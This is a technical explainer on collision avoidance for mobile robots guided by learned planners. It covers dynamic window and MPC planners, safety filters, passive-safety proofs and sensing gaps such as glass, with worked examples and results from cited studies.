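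The robot must react sooner to a person walking towards it than to a stationary obstacle. It takes 1.2 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second, so to avoid a person approaching at 1.4 metres per second, it must react when they are 2.4 metres away, compared with 0.7 metres for a stationary obstacle. The standard dynamic window approach treats every obstacle as stationary, which *RUMOR* (2024) identifies as a cause of collisions. Replanning from a fresh map helps, and the robot that Canh and colleagues tested kept adjusting its path around a person moving in a corridor four metres wide. Replanning helps much less when someone steps out of a doorway just ahead.

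### Planning several commands at once

The dynamic window approach also evaluates each command separately, without accounting for what the robot will have to do next. Stachniss and Burgard show that this can make a run slower. Their robot had to drive along a corridor and turn into an office. With the dynamic window approach, it reached the doorway too fast to turn, stopped, turned back and then went in, taking 48.5 seconds. Their own planner, which searches through sequences of speeds and turning rates, slowed the robot before the doorway and completed the run in 34.5 seconds.

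Going around an obstacle is similarly difficult. Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* that it takes three arcs: one away from the obstacle, one past it and one to line up with the route again. A program that scores single arcs never evaluates the three together. Trying every combination quickly becomes too slow, because 100 candidates per arc make a million sequences of three.

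**Model predictive control** finds a sequence by optimisation instead. For a waypoint w, a simple version chooses commands u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, within the motors' limits, to minimise

Σ |p_k − w|² + λ·Σ |u_k|²

subject to |p_k − o_k| ≥ R for every obstacle and every step k. Here p_k is the robot's predicted position at step k, o_k is the obstacle's predicted position, and R is the smallest distance allowed between them. The first sum pulls the robot towards the waypoint, and the second discourages violent commands. The robot carries out only the first command, and then the program solves the problem again with new sensor data.

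Unlike the dynamic window approach, model predictive control can slow down now to turn later. It can also use a different obstacle position at each step, so the robot can pass behind a pedestrian who will have moved on.

A planner that optimises over predicted motion also depends on accurate predictions and on the optimiser finding a solution in time. Even then, a plan that covers one second can satisfy every constraint and still end at full speed just in front of a wall, because the planner doesn't check what happens after that second. Engineers therefore need an extra condition, for example that the robot could still brake safely at the end of the plan.

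Shen and colleagues list versions with chance constraints, in which the program limits the probability of a collision, say to 1%, instead of ruling out collisions at the predicted positions.

**Potential fields** are a simpler method, which *RUMOR* describes as attractive forces that lead the robot to its goal and repulsive forces that drive it away from obstacles. The program adds the forces and moves the robot in the resulting direction. This needs very little computation, but the basic method has no list of candidate motions and no test that can reject a motion.

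The repulsion can also act too late. Suppose it starts half a metre from an obstacle and the delivery robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot can't brake harder than 1 m/s² and needs 0.7 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle however strong the computed force is. A wider field prevents this collision but makes it harder to get through doorways. The forces can also cancel out and leave the robot stuck at a point called a local minimum.

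### Avoidance as a constraint and avoidance as a cost

A local planner can handle collisions with a **hard constraint** or a **penalty**. With a hard constraint, it rejects any candidate motion that fails the collision check, however good it is otherwise. With a penalty, it worsens a candidate's score for being close to an obstacle, then picks the candidate with the best score. The two often produce the same motion, but an attractive enough waypoint can outweigh a penalty.

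Suppose the delivery robot has two candidate paths, each one metre long. The first goes straight ahead and hits the corner of a trolley. The second curves to the left, clears the trolley and ends 0.8 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the side. The program scores each path by squaring the distance from its end to the waypoint, then adding a penalty of 2 if the path causes a collision.

| Candidate | Total cost, waypoint 2 m straight ahead | Total cost, waypoint 10 m straight ahead |
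|---|---|---|
| Straight, hits the trolley | 1.00 + 2 = 3.00 | 81.00 + 2 = 83.00 |
| Curve, clears the trolley | 1.69 + 0 = 1.69 | 84.89 + 0 = 84.89 |

The robot goes round the trolley when given the nearer waypoint but drives into it when given the farther one. Only the learned planner's output differs between the two cases, since the trolley, the candidates and the penalty are the same. An error in the waypoint's scale could be enough to cause the collision. With a hard constraint, the program would have discarded the first candidate before calculating either total.

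A larger penalty makes the failure less likely. In this example, a penalty of 2 fails once the waypoint is more than about 5.3 metres away, while a penalty of 100 works up to about 250 metres. If the engineer also limits waypoints to 10 metres, a penalty of 4 is enough for these two candidates. Other candidates and obstacles need different penalties, so the engineer would have to find the worst case to be sure that a penalty is large enough. An infinite penalty avoids the problem by acting as a hard constraint, provided that the program never carries out a candidate whose cost is infinite. Stachniss and Burgard's route search assigns an infinite cost to every cell whose probability of being occupied is above 0.15.

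Planners described as using the dynamic window approach may treat collision avoidance as a strict rule or as one cost among several. *Gradient Field-Based Dynamic Window Approach for Collision Avoidance in Complex Environments* (2025) summarises the approach as choosing the candidate motion with the lowest cost, where collision avoidance and target tracking are both cost terms. *Robot Navigation Using Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models in Outdoor Environments* (2024) puts a vision-language model above a dynamic window planner. In its equations, only the robot's top speed and turning rate limit the candidates, and obstacle distance is one of three weighted terms. The paper describes the planner as ensuring collision-free motion, but that would also require a rule that discards colliding candidates. In the version by Fox and colleagues, the stopping condition discards them, and the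 clearance term only helps rank the motions that remain.

With hard constraints, one false reading in a doorway can eliminate every route through it, and the robot stops for an obstacle that isn't there. Engineers who use model predictive control sometimes let the optimiser violate a constraint with a penalty, so that it always returns an answer. This turns the constraint back into a cost term. A safer compromise is to keep a hard limit close to the robot's body and use a cost term to encourage more distance where there is room.

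### When the lower layer is also a trained model

Some systems, such as DualVLN from *Ground Slow, Move Fast*, replace the hand-written local planner with a second trained network. DualVLN's upper network, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs at 2 hertz and marks a target pixel in the camera image. A much smaller network runs at 30 hertz and generates a trajectory of 32 closely spaced points. The small network receives the target pixel indirectly, through a set of numbers taken from inside the large model, which carry more information than a single position could. It also compares the current image with the one the large model used, to estimate how far the robot has moved since then.

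The best argument for this design is that it can correct small errors in the waypoint. If the target pixel lands on the edge of a table instead of the floor beside it, a conventional system converts the pixel into a point on or behind the table. The small network can recognise the table in the image and aim for the floor next to it. It also needs little training data, since it came close to its best performance with 10% of the trajectories collected for the large model.

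In simulated buildings not seen in training, DualVLN followed written directions to within three metres of the goal in 64.3% of runs, compared with 56.9% for StreamVLN, which has no separate lower layer. The researchers also replaced DualVLN's small network with two other local planners, iPlanner and NavDP, both given perfect depth data. In a separate simulator, success fell from 63.6% to 47.1% with iPlanner and to 58.7% with NavDP. Both replacements are trained networks too, so the comparison doesn't show how DualVLN would do against a hand-written planner with a collision check.

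DualVLN did much worse when the researchers added moving simulated pedestrians, who never completely blocked the route. Its success rate fell to 37.2%, and its human collision rate was 35.4%. StreamVLN's collision rate was 36.4%, so the fast lower network made almost no difference to this measure. The lower network also stops compensating when the target pixel is badly wrong, especially close to obstacles. A separate collision check is most valuable in these cases.

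On the real robots, DualVLN sends its trajectories to a model predictive controller, which only tracks them. Model predictive control prevents collisions only if the engineer includes obstacles in the constraints.

In WayFinder, a drone system by Johnsen and Levorato, a small network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) flies the drone from depth images. A language model supplies a waypoint only when the drone has made too little progress over its last few steps. In the simulated neighbourhood used to train the small network, the drone reached its target in 84.9% of runs without the language model and 96.1% with its largest version. In a dense simulated city, the figures were 44.6% and 70.7%. The language model had the complete map in these tests, but the gains were similar when it had only the map built during the flight. The small network therefore performed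 poorly in an unfamiliar place, and better waypoints made up for much of the shortfall.

WayFinder combines a learned network with a hand-written rule that halts the drone if a short-range distance sensor detects an obstacle. Because this rule prevents collisions during training, Johnsen and Levorato left collisions out of the reward, and a blocked move only wastes a step. The reward therefore did little to train the network to keep away from obstacles, so flying it without the rule would be risky. A real drone would also need a sensor with a range longer than the drone's stopping distance.

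A learned local planner can avoid obstacles better than a conventional one in practice. Sharma and colleagues compared SACPlanner, a trained network, with the dynamic window approach, a conventional planner, on a real robot. The conventional planner sometimes drove so close to an obstacle that the lidar, which can't measure very short distances, stopped detecting it, and the robot ran into it. SACPlanner stayed further away and avoided these collisions, but its motion was slow and jerky even in open space. The researchers combined the two by using SACPlanner only when three readings in a row showed the route blocked, which improved navigation time by 26%. They also state that nobody can guarantee that a planner trained this way will always give a correct output.

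Without an explicit check, an engineer has no single place to enter the robot's width or braking rate. If a heavier load reduces the delivery robot's braking rate from 1 m/s² to 0.5, the engineer can change one number in the dynamic window approach, while a network may need new training data. Without the check, the engineer also can't point to a rule that would have rejected a particular bad trajectory.

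A learned lower layer can still be checked for collisions. DualVLN's small network can generate 32 trajectories in parallel in 0.03 seconds, and the robots in its real-world tests carried depth cameras. Conventional code could compare each trajectory with an obstacle map, discard any that would collide, and brake if none is left.

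## What can be proved whatever the waypoint is

When no checked trajectory is left, braking prevents a collision only if the robot still has room to stop. A local planner that ensures this in every cycle can rule out collisions for any sequence of waypoints, even random ones, as long as its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold.

### The argument by induction

Suppose the delivery robot always keeps a fallback manoeuvre in memory, in this case a complete plan for braking to a stop over floor that the program has checked. The robot starts at rest, so its first fallback is to stay where it is. In each cycle, the local planner then does the following:

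1. For each candidate motion, it predicts the robot's position and speed a tenth of a second later.
2. It looks for a braking manoeuvre from that predicted state.
3. It accepts the candidate if both the motion and the braking manoeuvre stay clear of every obstacle.
4. If it has accepted any candidates, it carries out the one that leads best towards the waypoint, and stores the braking manoeuvre that goes with it.
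5. If it has accepted none, it carries out the next tenth of a second of the fallback in memory and keeps the rest as the new fallback.

In either case the robot gets through the cycle without a collision and ends it with a collision-free fallback in memory, so the next cycle starts in the same condition. The robot also has a collision-free fallback when it starts the first cycle, so by induction it gets through every cycle without a collision.

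The program uses the waypoint only in step 4, so the waypoint can't make it accept a motion that has no fallback. Mitsch and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proofs about the dynamic window approach. They leave out the scoring step and prove that every candidate that reaches that step is safe, so their result holds for any scoring rule and any source of waypoints.

The fallback must be a manoeuvre that the robot can continue indefinitely, or one that ends in a state it can maintain indefinitely, but it doesn't have to be braking. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) gives the example of a plane, which can circle instead. The states from which the robot can avoid collision for ever, given the assumptions made, form its **safe set**. A program that considers only straight-line braking will recognise only part of this set, so it will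 reject some safe motions. This hinders the robot's progress but does not cause collisions.

### Inevitable collisions

A simpler program might check only that the next motion doesn't touch anything. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 40 centimetres away, in a corridor too narrow for it to turn. The next tenth of a second of motion passes this check, because it ends with the robot about 30 centimetres from the wall. But the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 50 centimetres to stop, so even if it starts braking fully now, it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second.

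Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does next. Whether a state meets this definition depends on how the robot and the obstacles move. Requiring a fallback keeps the robot out of these states, because a state with a valid fallback can't be one of them.

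LaValle's textbook, in the section *The region of inevitable collision*, uses the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a large wall. It adds that this region is almost the same as the obstacles themselves at low speeds and grows dramatically with speed. For a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² in front of a wall, the region is half a centimetre deep at 0.1 metres per second and 4.5 metres deep at 3 metres per second. A program that checks only for present collisions can therefore work well in slow tests and fail when someone raises the speed limit.

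### Passive safety

The original guarantee is impossible to keep around moving people. If the program's only information about a person is that they walk no faster than V, then after t seconds they could be anywhere within V·t of where they started. This circle grows until it fills the corridor, after which no path is certain to be free. Bouraine and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee absolute safety in an unknown environment with moving objects without making questionable assumptions about it.

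**Passive safety** is a weaker guarantee than avoiding every collision. It means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. A state is passively safe if the robot can brake to a stop without a collision, wherever the obstacles could go in the meantime. The program therefore only has to look ahead to the point where the robot has stopped, rather than indefinitely. Someone can still walk into the stationary robot, but if every moving object followed the same rule, none of them would collide.

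A person walking towards the delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds that the robot takes to stop from 1 metre per second. The robot travels another 0.7 metres while stopping, so they must start at least 2.5 metres apart for the robot to stop before they meet. If the person is only 2 metres away when the robot's reaction time begins, they meet while the robot is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second.

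The same applies to people the robot can't see. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the sensors' view as a possible moving object, and show that a program that accounts for these objects does not need to consider the hidden space behind the edge. The delivery robot must therefore assume that a person could step out of any doorway it can't see into. If the edge of the doorway is 1 metre ahead, the robot may go no faster than about 0.37 metres per second.

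Passive safety also allows the robot to stop in a bad place, such as right in front of someone pushing a heavy trolley. Mitsch and colleagues therefore consider a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. This adds V·τ + V²/(2b) to the distance, where τ is the other party's reaction time and b their braking rate. For a person who walks at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and slows down at 2 m/s², it adds 1.3 metres.

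### Machine-checked proofs for the dynamic window approach

Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for the dynamic window approach with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with physical motion. In their model, the robot may brake at any time. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

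Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacles' maximum speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach during the braking. The third covers the time until the next decision and is calculated for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates as hard as it can until then and so needs longer to brake.

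For the delivery robot, with A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.2 seconds, the formula gives 3.0 metres. This is more than the 2.5 metres calculated above because the formula allows for the robot speeding up. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that uses the robot's planned acceleration, and for a robot that holds its speed this gives 2.5 metres again.

The proof formalizes the induction argument. Every cycle preserves the property that, while the robot is moving, its distance to each obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + V·v/b. The proof uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so it covers every combination of speeds and braking rates. Further proofs cover any number of obstacles, obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions, and bounded errors in the measured position and speed. A position error of up to 10 centimetres, for example, adds 10 centimetres to the required distance.

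Weaker braking has a much larger effect. If a slippery floor can halve the delivery robot's braking rate, the required distance grows from 3.0 to 5.6 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues also calculated the speed limits their conditions set for a robot that decides every 0.05 seconds and can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s². With the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, it may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s.

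These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the robot, so a mistake in the program's code could still cause a collision. An earlier project did use another theorem prover, Isabelle, to check that a C program matched the specification of the dynamic window approach. The proofs also can't show that the model is realistic, so Mitsch and colleagues describe how to turn the proofs into monitors that run on the real robot and check whether its behaviour still fits the model. Their results also apply to a different planner if a program checks each of its decisions against the same conditions.

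### Four ways to construct the guarantee

The braking distance of a wheeled robot on a flat floor has a simple formula. For drones, legged robots and cars on ice, engineers need more general methods. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of safety filter that represent the safe set differently. A fourth method, FaSTrack, accounts for the difference between a planned path and the robot's real motion. In the formulas below, x is the robot's state (such as its position, heading and speed), u is a command, and d is a disturbance, such as wind or a slipping wheel.

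**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** computes the safe set in advance. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative sign inside the obstacle. The method gives each state the value

V(x) = max_u min_d min_t l(x(t))

V is the closest the robot would ever come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible while the disturbances were as bad as possible. If V is positive, the robot can avoid a collision. For a robot heading straight for a wall at distance D and speed v, with braking rate a and no disturbances, V is D − v²/(2a). It is positive when v < √(2·D·a), which is the stopping condition of the dynamic window approach.

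In most cases no such formula exists, and a program has to compute V on a grid of states, working backwards from the collisions. Each added state variable multiplies the number of grid cells. According to *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025), grid solvers only work for fewer than five state variables. Once the program has V, the filter passes every command while V is positive, and at the boundary it allows only commands that keep V from falling.

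A neural network can approximate V for obstacles that the robot has just detected. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains networks to predict only a non-negative correction and subtracts it from the measured distance. A prediction error therefore can't make a mapped obstacle look safe to drive through, but it can make the correction too small, so that an inevitable collision state counts as safe.

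**Control barrier functions** avoid the grid. The engineer supplies a function b(x) that is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. In each cycle, the filter finds the command closest to the desired one, u_des, by solving

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to b(x_{k+1}) − b(x_k) ≥ −γ·b(x_k)

with γ between 0 and 1. The constraint lets b shrink by at most a fraction γ per cycle, so b can't become negative if it starts out positive. With b = D − v²/(2a) and γ = 0.1, a value of 0.5 metres may fall to 0.45 in the next cycle but no lower. The robot therefore slows down gradually as it approaches the wall. Full braking keeps this b constant, so the filter can always find a permitted command.

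The difficult part is finding a suitable b. The plain distance, b = D, doesn't work for a robot that needs time to stop. When the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, b is still positive, but no command the motors can carry out satisfies the constraint. Knoedler and colleagues construct b during the run by simulating a simple policy and recording how close it comes to violating a constraint. They prove that this gives a valid barrier function if the simulation always lasts long enough to include the moment when the policy comes closest to a violation. For a policy that brakes among stationary obstacles, simulating until the robot has stopped is enough.

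**Predictive safety filters** plan a new fallback in every cycle. Given the desired command, the filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, …, u_{T−1} by solving

minimise |u₀ − u_des|² subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 and x_T ∈ S

The function f predicts the robot's motion, and g expresses limits such as clearance and motor power. S is a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still in free space. Only the first command has to stay close to the desired one, and the rest form the fallback. The condition x_T ∈ S requires the plan to end in one of these safe states, which plain model predictive control may not do.

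This method doesn't need a precomputed safe set, but the program has to solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* also describes a simpler variant, model predictive shielding, in which the program simulates a fixed backup policy. If the simulation shows that the robot could not recover after the desired command, the backup policy takes over.

**FaSTrack** lets a planner use a simple model of the robot, for example a point that can turn instantly. A real drone can't follow such a path exactly and will overshoot the corners. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, calculate in advance how far it can stray. Let e be the drone's position error relative to the moving point on the path. The calculation has the form

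E = min over the tracker's commands, max over paths and disturbances, max over time, of |e|

with the drone starting from a suitable state. The tracker can keep the error within E for every path that the simple model allows. The engineer enlarges the obstacles by E, and any path that is then clear for the point is also clear for the drone. As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the calculation uses only the error between robot and plan. It does not involve a map, so the result also applies in buildings the drone has never visited.

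The 2017 version worked in simulation with a three-dimensional planner and a drone model with ten state variables. The journal version, *FaSTrack* (2021), adds a car and a drone guided by model predictive control, and leaves sensing errors to future work.

A learned planner could supply the path too, but the bound holds only if the path respects the simple model's speed limit. Another program still has to check the path against the enlarged obstacles. The bound also takes up space, and if E is 10 centimetres, it uses up the delivery robot's whole 10-centimetre margin.

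### One filter under five controllers

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, tested whether a single filter can protect a robot whatever planner is driving it. They used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The planner commands a forward speed and a turning rate, which the filter can change before they reach the separate controller that moves the legs.

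The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a model in which the robot has only a position and a heading. Lin and colleagues treat everything the model leaves out, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance. They solved the reachability problem for 1,000 random layouts of round obstacles, each on a grid of 600,000 cells, and trained a neural network to predict V from a lidar scan, the robot's state and a limit on the disturbance.

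Two additions deal with errors in the network and the model. The first is a calibration that subtracts 0.49 metres from the network's estimate of V. On the validation data, the network overestimated V by more than this in at most 1% of cases. The second is a running estimate of the disturbance. The program compares the robot's position with the one the simple model predicted two seconds earlier. On a slippery floor the difference grows, and the filter intervenes earlier.

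The researchers ran each of five controllers ten times through a course of walls and round obstacles, with and without the filter. They then repeated the runs with an oil-soaked sheet on the floor just before the first obstacle. The naive planner in the table heads straight for the goal and ignores obstacles.

| Controller | Collisions in 10 runs, normal floor: unfiltered / filtered | Collisions in 10 runs, slippery floor: unfiltered / filtered |
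|---|---|---|
| Learned end-to-end policy | 1 / 0 | 9 / 1 |
| Sampling-based planner, learned walking | 5 / 1 | 9 / 2 |
| Sampling-based planner, conventional walking | 5 / 0 | 10 / 1 |
| Naive planner, learned walking | 10 / 0 | 10 / 2 |
| Naive planner, conventional walking | 10 / 0 | 10 / 3 |
| Total | 31 / 1 | 48 / 9 |

The runs with the naive planner come closest to testing arbitrary waypoints. Without the filter, the robot crashed in every run. With the filter, on the normal floor, it never collided in 20 runs, reaching the goal in 18 and running out of time in the other two. In a separate demonstration, a person with a remote control repeatedly tried to drive the robot into a pillar, and the filter steered it away.

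The filter also did better on the slippery floor than ABS, a safety system other researchers had designed specifically for the learned end-to-end policy. The policy collided in eight of ten runs with ABS and in one with the new filter.

In simulations, the filter needed both additions to prevent most collisions, so the network's predictions alone would have been a poor safeguard. Over 100 runs, the naive planner collided 80 times without the filter and 8 times with it. When the filter ran without the calibration, the planner collided 55 times, and without the disturbance estimate it collided 79 times.

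The theory requires an exact V and a correct limit on the disturbance. The real robot had neither, so its ten remaining collisions don't contradict the theory. Lin and colleagues mention disturbances above the estimated limit, errors in the network, and a delay before the estimate reflects a change in the floor. A robot that steps onto oil at full speed can crash during that delay. The 1% figure describes the validation data, and the error rate may be higher in real places that look different.

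In narrow corridors the filter was too cautious to be useful, so the researchers switched off the calibration there and ignored all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The robot got through, but without the calibration's protection against network errors.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume nothing about the learned planner. Engineers can retrain or replace it without proving anything again. They do make assumptions about everything else:

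| Assumption | Example for the delivery robot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | The robot has a valid fallback when the planner takes over | Someone switches to automatic control just in front of a wall |
| Dynamics | It brakes at 1 m/s² or more | A heavy parcel lengthens the braking distance |
| Disturbance bounds | Slipping and pushes stay below a stated limit | The floor is wet |
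| Obstacle motion | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second | A child runs down the corridor |
| Timing | The program reacts within 0.2 seconds | Another program overloads the computer |
| Complete sensing | The map shows every obstacle within reach, and space marked free is free | The lidar misses a glass door |

The induction also relies on the assumption about obstacle motion, because the robot may need a stored fallback several cycles after the program checked it. The fallback is still valid if the program checked it against every place that people could reach in that time. If the program checked only where people were standing, someone may have since walked into the braking path and made the fallback invalid.

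Engineers can make each assumption safer by choosing a more pessimistic number, but the robot then has to keep more distance or drive more slowly. For example, allowing for a person who runs at 3 metres per second increases the delivery robot's required distance from 2.5 to 4.3 metres.

A filter with a proof can do worse than one without if its model leaves out something important. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot on a floor littered with objects that it must not step on, such as phones and cables. They compared filters based on control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with their own, which searches for safer footholds in a full physics simulation. The first two filters used a model that reduces the robot to a single moving unit without legs, so their proofs did not apply to its feet, and the robot touched more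 objects with them than with the new filter. The test favoured the new filter, because its designers ran the test and gave their filter the exact position of every object.

### Design choices that void the argument

Even if all the assumptions hold, a design can break the induction. The most common way is to only penalise collisions, which allows a distant enough waypoint to outweigh the penalty for hitting a trolley. The optimiser in *Shield-Loco* gives colliding motions a large penalty, and the simulated robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps on average.

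A constraint that the optimiser may violate in return for a penalty carries a similar risk, which depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the violation, s. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one, a large enough penalty proportional to s prevents violations whenever the constraint can be met. A penalty on s² alone doesn't guarantee this, because it is almost zero for very small violations. The quadruped filter of Lin and colleagues uses 1,000·s², so whenever it has to correct a command, it stops slightly short of the full correction.

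The argument also fails if the program has nothing safe to do when the solver fails. The solver may run out of time or find no solution, and some programs then repeat the last command. If that command was "1 metre per second straight ahead", the robot keeps going towards whatever made the problem unsolvable. Step 5 of the induction prevents this by continuing the stored fallback, which needs no new solution. If plans are not required to end in a safe state, the robot may have no fallback to carry out when the next attempt fails, although Knoedler and colleagues note that engineers often run model predictive control this way and that it works well in practice.

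A component that changes commands after the check can also invalidate the check. For example, if a smoothing program averages each command with the previous one to make the ride gentler, the robot brakes later than the fallback specified and may need more room than the planner checked. The check has to run after the smoothing or include it in its model.

Finally, the learned planner may control more than the waypoint. A language model that can reduce the obstacle margin to get through a door, raise the speed limit or mark an obstacle as passable can change the result of the check. The induction covers every possible waypoint, but not changes to the quantities on which the check depends. The learned planner can safely output a preference for higher speed if the local planner uses it only to choose among motions that pass the check. The braking rate, the minimum margin and the assumed speed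 of people should be fixed in the local planner, where the learned planner can't change them.

Even a more cautious setting can leave the robot stuck if it takes effect at the wrong moment. If the margin grows from 10 to 30 centimetres while the robot is 20 centimetres from a wall, the robot's current position fails the new check, and the program may reject every motion, including those that lead away from the wall. The program should keep the old margin until the robot reaches a state that satisfies the new one.

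## What the sensors miss, and the errors both layers share

The proofs apply to the obstacle map, which may not match the building. If the map shows a glass door as free floor, the local planner finds a braking manoeuvre across that floor and accepts the motion, and the robot drives into the door even though the planner has followed all its rules. An engineer who doubts the brakes can assume a lower braking rate, but allowing for an obstacle missing from the map is harder.

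### How the map and the building come to differ

Guo, Lin and colleagues explain in *GlassGuard* (2026) that glass may let a lidar's laser light through, reflect it away or return only a weak signal. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), a lidar detects glass reliably only from close by and nearly head-on.

In an occupancy grid, a beam that passes through glass does more harm than a missing reading. If the beam goes through a glass door and hits a wall three metres behind it, the program marks every cell along the beam up to the wall as free, including the door's cell, and later scans from the same direction reinforce the mistake.

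In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies smashed through the glass of Chicago bus shelters within 48 hours (*Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters*, Popular Science). Neither company had explained the cause. One robot was almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly turning towards it, so a steering or position error is as plausible as undetected glass.

Guo and colleagues wrote a program that adds missing glass to the robot's map. A neural network finds panes in the camera image, lidar points on the surrounding frames give their positions in metres, and a geometric test rejects panes whose direction doesn't fit the image. They tested it on recordings from nine scenes, covering 2.1 kilometres of driving. On average, its map contained 89% of the visible glass within two metres of the robot with one-metre grid cells, and 81% with half-metre cells.

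An older method, MonoGlass3D, reached 98% on the coarser grid, but it marked about 290 free cells as occupied at any moment, compared with 15 for the new program. The new program takes about 0.74 seconds per image, which an engineer has to count as reaction time when the obstacle is glass. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers about 74 centimetres in that time.

Other things go missing for simpler reasons:

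| In the building | In the obstacle map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A low box on the floor | Nothing | The lidar scans above it |
| A table | Four thin legs | The lidar scans below the table top |
| A staircase going down | Free space | There is no surface to detect |
| A chair beside the robot | Nothing | It is outside the camera's view |
| A person behind a corner | Unknown or free space | The wall blocks the view |
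| A person running | A person further away | The person has moved since the scan |

In the simulation described in *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026), the lidar missed a bottle, a low box and a medium-height box, and detected only part of a chair. A depth camera detected all four. Depth cameras also miss some objects. In the LB-WayPtNav trials, one missed shiny bicycle frames and black tyres.

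To handle a staircase, the program must treat floor as free only once a sensor has measured it, rather than assuming, as is usual, that floor is free until a sensor detects an obstacle.

The same choice arises for all unknown space. If the program treats unknown space as free, the robot can go round a blind corner at full speed. If the program treats it as occupied, the robot may find no route to any waypoint it can't already see. The induction argument only requires the next short motion and the fallback manoeuvre to stay on floor that the sensors have measured. The rest of the route can cross unknown space, as long as the robot can still stop before entering it.

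This compromise requires a map that distinguishes unknown space from free space. Some programs store only a list of obstacle points, so they treat any place without a point as free, including places the sensor failed to measure.

### CARE: obstacle positions from the same camera image

CARE, the module by Kim and colleagues that turns a learned trajectory away from obstacles, shows how much protection an imperfect map can give. It needs no sensor beyond the camera that the navigation model already uses. In each cycle, the program does the following:

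1. A trained network, UniDepthV2, estimates the distance to the surface at each point of the camera image.
2. The program converts these distances into positions, discards those above the robot or beyond about a metre, and keeps the nearest point in each of a series of strips.
3. For each waypoint p on the learned trajectory, it adds up the repulsion from all the obstacle points o.
4. It takes the waypoint with the strongest repulsion and rotates the whole trajectory towards the direction of that force, by at most 45 degrees.
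5. If the new heading is more than 30 degrees from straight ahead, the robot turns on the spot before it drives on.

The repulsion in step 3 is

F(p) = Σ (p − o) / |p − o|⁴

Each term points from the obstacle to the waypoint with strength 1/d³ at distance d, so halving the distance makes the push eight times as strong. The equation printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would pull the trajectory towards the obstacles.

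If the delivery robot's waypoint is 50 centimetres straight ahead, and the only obstacle point is 80 centimetres ahead and 10 centimetres to the right, the force points backwards and to the left, 162 degrees from straight ahead. The program limits the rotation to 45 degrees, and the robot turns left on the spot.

Kim and colleagues tested CARE on three robots with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. In one test, NoMaD explored a small area containing ten boxes until the robot hit something or travelled 30 metres. In another, NoMaD and ViNT followed stored images along a 24-metre corridor with 15 boxes.

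| Robot | Camera's field of view | Mean distance before first collision, without / with CARE | Fewer collisions in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | 170° | 2.02 m / 21.67 m | 100% |
| TurtleBot4 | 89.5° | 1.39 m / 4.55 m | 50–57% |
| RoboMaster | 120° | 2.91 m / 8.52 m | 80–88% |

The distances come from 20 runs per entry, and the improvement is too large to be luck. The corridor figures are less certain because each model made only ten runs per robot with CARE and ten without. The 50% reduction, for example, is a fall from two collisions to one. CARE also helped the robots reach the end of the corridor, but runs took up to 24% longer. NoMaD on the LoCoBot reached the end in 50% of runs without CARE and 90% with it.

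The researchers then staged 30 encounters with people for each model on the LoCoBot. In each, a person stepped in from the side, overtook the robot and stopped in front of it, or walked up to it and stopped. NoMaD collided in 28 encounters and ViNT in 27. With CARE, neither model collided.

Thirty encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%. The test was also easier than it would be for a faster robot. At 0.2 metres per second, a robot can stop within a few centimetres, so a detection range of one metre is enough. The delivery robot, at 1 metre per second, must start reacting when an approaching person is 2.5 metres away.

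Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions on the other two robots to errors by the depth network, especially on plain surfaces and in difficult light, and to obstacles outside the camera's view. The RoboMaster's camera sits at the front, so during a turn the camera passes an obstacle before the body does, and the side of the robot then hits the obstacle. CARE uses only the current image, so it keeps no record of obstacles that have left the view. A map that kept them for a few seconds could prevent some of these collisions.

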